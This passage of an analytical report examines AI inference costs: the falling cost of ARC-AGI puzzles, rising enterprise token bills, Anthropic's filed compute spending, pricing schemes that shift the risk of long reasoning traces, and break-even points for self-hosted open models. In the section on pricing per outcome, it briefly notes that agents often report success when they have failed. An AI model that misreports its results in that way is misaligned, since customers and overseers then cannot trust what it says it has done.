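The cost per puzzle fell about 300-fold in a year from o3-preview to GPT-5.1, if o3-preview cost $200 per puzzle. OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so any estimate of its cost depends on an assumed token price. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* originally put the cost at $27 per puzzle. According to Data Phoenix, the $200 estimate uses the price of o1-pro, the most expensive model in Du's data at $150 per million input tokens. OpenAI later sold o3 at $10 per million input tokens. If output prices differed in the same proportion,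 the same tokens would have cost about $13 at o3's price.

The cost per puzzle therefore fell about 300-fold, 40-fold or 20-fold from the preview to GPT-5.1, depending on the price chosen for the preview. Even a 20-fold fall is far faster than any of Du's price trends. GPT-5.1's cost per puzzle is also well below the $5 or so that ARC Prize had paid people to solve one. A company that keeps the same standard can expect its cost per task to fall quickly, even with a reasoning model.

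Most companies keep raising their standard, and the highest scores remain expensive. In November 2025, Gemini 3 Deep Think, a version of Gemini 3 that reasons for longer, scored 87.5% at an estimated $44 per puzzle. It scored 12.5 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro at 90 times the cost. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* now lists the interactive test first. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on that test's public tasks, so companies still have plenty of room to spend more on higher scores.

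### More tokens per task, or more tasks

A rising bill can hide very different changes. In this invented example, a company's bill for output tokens rises from $10,000 a month to $48,000 in a year:

| | Last year | This year | Effect on the bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per million tokens | $50 | $40 | × 0.8 |
| Tokens per task | 20,000 | 40,000 | × 2 |
| Tasks per month | 10,000 | 30,000 | × 3 |
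| Bill per month | $10,000 | $48,000 | × 4.8 |
| Cost per task | $1.00 | $1.60 | × 1.6 |

The bill rose by 380%, but the cost per task rose by 60%. For the original 10,000 tasks, the company would have paid $16,000. The other $32,000 paid for 20,000 more tasks, which may be money well spent. The $6,000 increase on the original tasks has to be justified by better results from reasoning.

Spending has risen. *Anthropic*, a profile by the research firm Sacra that draws on the filing and its November update, puts Anthropic's net revenue retention at about 900%, meaning existing customers were spending roughly nine times as much as a year earlier. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 over 12 months, up from 950 a year before. Those 11,900 customers brought in an average of about $2.2 million each.

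Growth in use has also outweighed price cuts. Anthropic estimates that its price reductions lowered its revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters of 2026, but revenue still rose by $5.4 billion, to $17.0 billion. With the same usage and no cuts, it would have risen by about $6 billion, so the cuts reduced growth by only about a tenth. These totals don't separate the effect of longer traces from that of extra tasks or new customers.

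Employers pay less than $75 a month on average for each Claude Enterprise user who does not write code, according to the filing. Software work can cost much more, because agents repeatedly read and rewrite large amounts of code.

Some customers are unhappy with what they get for the money. *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (Axios, 2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called corporate concern about costs "the most fair criticism of AI so far". The consulting firm Bain surveyed nearly 1,000 companies that had invested in AI and concluded that "the value didn't arrive".

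Lari Hämäläinen, one of the McKinsey partners in Estrada's report, gives a similar explanation for the rising bills. He says a given level of intelligence has become far cheaper, but companies ask for much more reasoning and hand agents much more work. He adds that AI vendors keep some of the efficiency gains as profit.

Hämäläinen also offers a rule of thumb for when an agent is worthwhile. If a person needs an hour for a task and six minutes to verify an agent's version, the agent can begin to create value once it succeeds more than 10% of the time. The rule leaves out the cost of tokens, which is easy to add:

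break-even success rate = (model cost + cost of verification) ÷ cost of doing the task by hand

At $60 an hour, verification costs $6 and doing the task by hand costs $60. If tokens were free, the agent would break even at the 10% success rate he gives. The 30-call agent task described earlier costs $4.22 on Claude Fable 5.2, which raises the break-even rate to 17%. Without caching, the same task costs $18.24, which raises the rate to 40%.

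### What Anthropic's filing shows about its costs

Anthropic's accounts give the first detailed view of what a leading AI company spends on computing. The company spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter, or 58 cents per dollar of revenue, up from 48 cents in the second quarter.

Over the long term, Anthropic's earnings per dollar spent on computing have risen, from about 40 cents in early 2025 to $2.08 by the second quarter of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO* (Lorica, 2026). That figure then fell to $1.72. Anthropic attributes the decline in its margin mainly to $5 billion of expensive short-term compute.

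The headline of Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, links that purchase to the company's return to a loss. The loss also includes about $2 billion of charges for matching donations, without which Anthropic would have made an operating profit of about $1.4 billion. The loss is therefore not evidence that Anthropic loses money on long traces.

As Lorica points out, the computing expense covers training as well as serving customers, so it can't be used to calculate what a token costs to generate. But if it includes all the cost of serving, then serving took at most 58 cents of each revenue dollar on average. At that rate, an answer from Fable 5.2 priced at 22 cents would cost Anthropic at most about 13 cents.

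Outside estimates are lower. The economist DeLong cites a calculation by the research firm SemiAnalysis that Anthropic's gross margin on serving its models rose from about 38% to more than 70% within a year. At 70%, the 22-cent answer would cost less than 7 cents to produce. This agrees with Hämäläinen's remark that vendors keep some of the gains, but the estimate predates the filing.

### Who carries the risk of a long trace

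The length of a reasoning trace is hard to predict, so under any price someone bears the risk that it runs longer than expected. Pricing arrangements differ mainly in who bears that risk.

| Arrangement | Who pays when a trace runs long | Who pays for a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Metered tokens | Customer | Customer |
| Price per message | Provider | Customer |
| Flat subscription with limits | Provider up to the limit, then the user | The same |
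| Credits | Depends on what a credit buys | Customer |
| Price per outcome | Seller | Seller |

**Metered tokens** leave the customer with all the risk. They brought in 79% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026, and subscriptions the rest. OpenAI has also moved eligible ChatGPT business customers from per-message to per-token rates. On GPT-6 Sol, which costs $10 per million output tokens, a 500-token reply costs half a cent without reasoning and 5.5 cents after 5,000 reasoning tokens. Under the per-message rate, both would have cost the same. Now an employee who selects Extra High effort in ChatGPT raises the employer's bill, usually without seeing it, so companies may want to use OpenAI's budgets and user limits.

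**Flat subscriptions** protect users from the cost of extra tokens until they reach a limit. Claude Pro costs $20 a month. At Fable 5.2's API price, $20 buys 500,000 output tokens, or about 90 of the 22-cent answers. Subscribers who use more than that get a discount on the API price, partly paid for by those who use less. The provider can shift the risk back to users by tightening the limits, and Anthropic lists changing usage limits among the business risks in its filing. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *How Anthropic makes money* expects subscriptions to disappear as customers move to usage billing.

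**Credits** are units that customers buy and the provider deducts as they use the service. The provider sets the exchange rate, so a lower token price may not reach customers who pay this way. When OpenAI lowered the price of GPT-5.6 Sol in a promotion, it left its older credit rates and the usage included in its plans unchanged. The premium for speed can also be different for included usage. Fast mode on GPT-6 Astra costs twice the standard rate in dollars but uses up a subscriber's allowance 2.5 times as quickly.

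**Price per outcome** puts the risk on the seller, who may have its agent reason less than the customer would like. Suppose a company charges $1 for each support request that its agent resolves. Each attempt costs 30 cents in tokens, and 60% succeed. On 100 requests, the seller earns $60 and spends $30, for a profit of $30. If doubling the reasoning raises the success rate to 75%, the seller earns $75 but spends $60, so its profit halves to $15.

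The customer would prefer the longer traces. If an employee spends $5 worth of time on each unresolved request, the 15 extra successes save the customer $75 and cost it $15 in fees. The extra tokens cost the seller $30, so the longer traces are worth buying overall, but the seller has no reason to buy them unless the customer pays more per success. The customer also has to check that requests have been resolved, since agents often report success when they have failed.

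OpenAI advises customers to judge AI by the cost per successful task, but under its list pricing they pay for tokens whether or not the task succeeds.

#### Who pays for capacity that nobody uses

Metering shifts the risk of long traces to customers, but the provider still bears the risk that demand falls. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counts seven infrastructure contracts worth $630 billion, and Anthropic cannot cancel 70% of that value. The November update to the filing puts all of Anthropic's commitments, including some it can still end, at $895.4 billion. About $69.8 billion falls due within a year, while customers have signed contracts for only $13.8 billion of future revenue.

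Kahn (2026) notes in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that those customers can leave at any time. Sacra gives the example of Spellbook, a maker of contract-review software, which moved much of its spending on models to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing product. A large customer can use this freedom to negotiate lower rates. A provider with computing capacity to fill has good reason to agree, and also to encourage longer traces.

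### When owned hardware is cheaper

A company can avoid paying per token by running an open model on its own server. Wani and colleagues at Lenovo measured the cost of generating tokens with six models on the eight-chip server described earlier, which costs $1.013 million over five years. With the server at full use, buying tokens from a cloud service cost 2 to 26 times as much as generating them on the server.

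Few companies keep a server fully busy, and the cost per token rises as use falls:

own cost per token = cost per token at full use ÷ share of capacity used

The server breaks even when its cost per token equals the cloud price, which happens when the share of capacity used is one divided by Lenovo's ratio. The table also gives the break-even number of tokens per day, which is the server's daily cost of $547 divided by the cloud price.

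| Model | Cloud price per million | Own cost per million at full use | Ratio | Break-even use | Tokens per day at break-even |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | $3.60 | $0.142 | 25.6 | 4% | 150 million |
| Qwen3.6-27B | $3.60 | $0.181 | 20.0 | 5% | 150 million |
| Qwen3-235B | $2.15 | $0.162 | 13.6 | 7% | 250 million |
| Gemma 4 26B | $0.30 | $0.067 | 4.5 | 22% | 1.8 billion |
| Qwen3-32B | $0.52 | $0.196 | 2.8 | 36% | 1.1 billion |
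| Gemma 4 31B | $0.37 | $0.192 | 2.0 | 50% | 1.5 billion |

At 5,500 output tokens per answer, Qwen3.5-397B breaks even at about 28,000 answers a day and Gemma 4 31B at about 270,000. Use here means the server's output as a share of its maximum, which depends on batching and on how much of the day the server is busy.

#### Are the cloud prices the lowest available?

The break-even points depend heavily on the cloud prices, which Wani and colleagues took from Artificial Analysis in late May 2026. Those prices differ by a factor of twelve between models, while their own costs differ by a factor of three. Two of the prices look odd. Qwen3.6-27B costs as much as a model with almost 15 times as many weights, and seven times as much as the similar-sized Qwen3-32B.

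At least two of the prices were not the lowest available. The *OckBench* costs given earlier work out to $2.35 per million tokens for Qwen3.5-397B and $3.20 for Qwen3.6-27B, which raises break-even use to about 6% for both. If a cloud service offered Qwen3.6-27B at the price of Qwen3-32B, break-even would rise to 35%. Lenovo sells servers, so a buyer should recalculate break-even with the cheapest reliable offer for the model they want.

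The $1.013 million does not appear to include staff. If the company needs one engineer at $200,000 a year to run the server, the five-year cost roughly doubles, and so does every break-even point. Qwen3.5-397B would then break even at 8% use, and Gemma 4 31B at almost 100%, which no real service can sustain.

#### Falling prices and the owner

Whether buying a server saves money also depends on how fast cloud token prices fall over the next five years. Du estimates that middle-tier prices halve every 1.55 years. At that rate, the $3.60 model would cost $0.38 by the end of the fifth year, and the use needed to break even would rise from 4% to 37%. If the price of Gemma 4 31B halved every 1.10 years, the cloud would be cheaper than even a fully busy server after about a year.

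The owner would probably do better than this. Du's trends compare successive generations of models, and the price of any one model may fall more slowly. The owner can also install newer models and better software on the same machine. Du attributes almost all of the fall in token costs to such improvements and almost none to better chips. That split is uncertain, because Du credits software and model design with any decline that hardware does not explain, but an old server should still benefit from many of the advances in models and software.

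Owning the hardware also changes the cost of a long trace. On a server with spare capacity, another 10,000 reasoning tokens cost little more than electricity, so a company can afford to run overnight work at high effort. When the server is full, a long trace delays other users instead of adding to a bill. Wani and colleagues recommend owned hardware for steady, recurring work and suggest that cloud services may still be better for irregular demand. A company could send its steady load to its own server and its peaks to the cloud.

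This option exists only for open models, so a company that needs Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra cannot run it on its own server, even if it could keep the server busy. If an open model succeeds less often on the company's tasks, the extra failures can easily cost more than the company saves on tokens. Even if the tokens were free, the company would save at most the 22 cents that the Fable 5.2 answer costs, which pays for about 13 seconds of an employee's time at $60 an hour.
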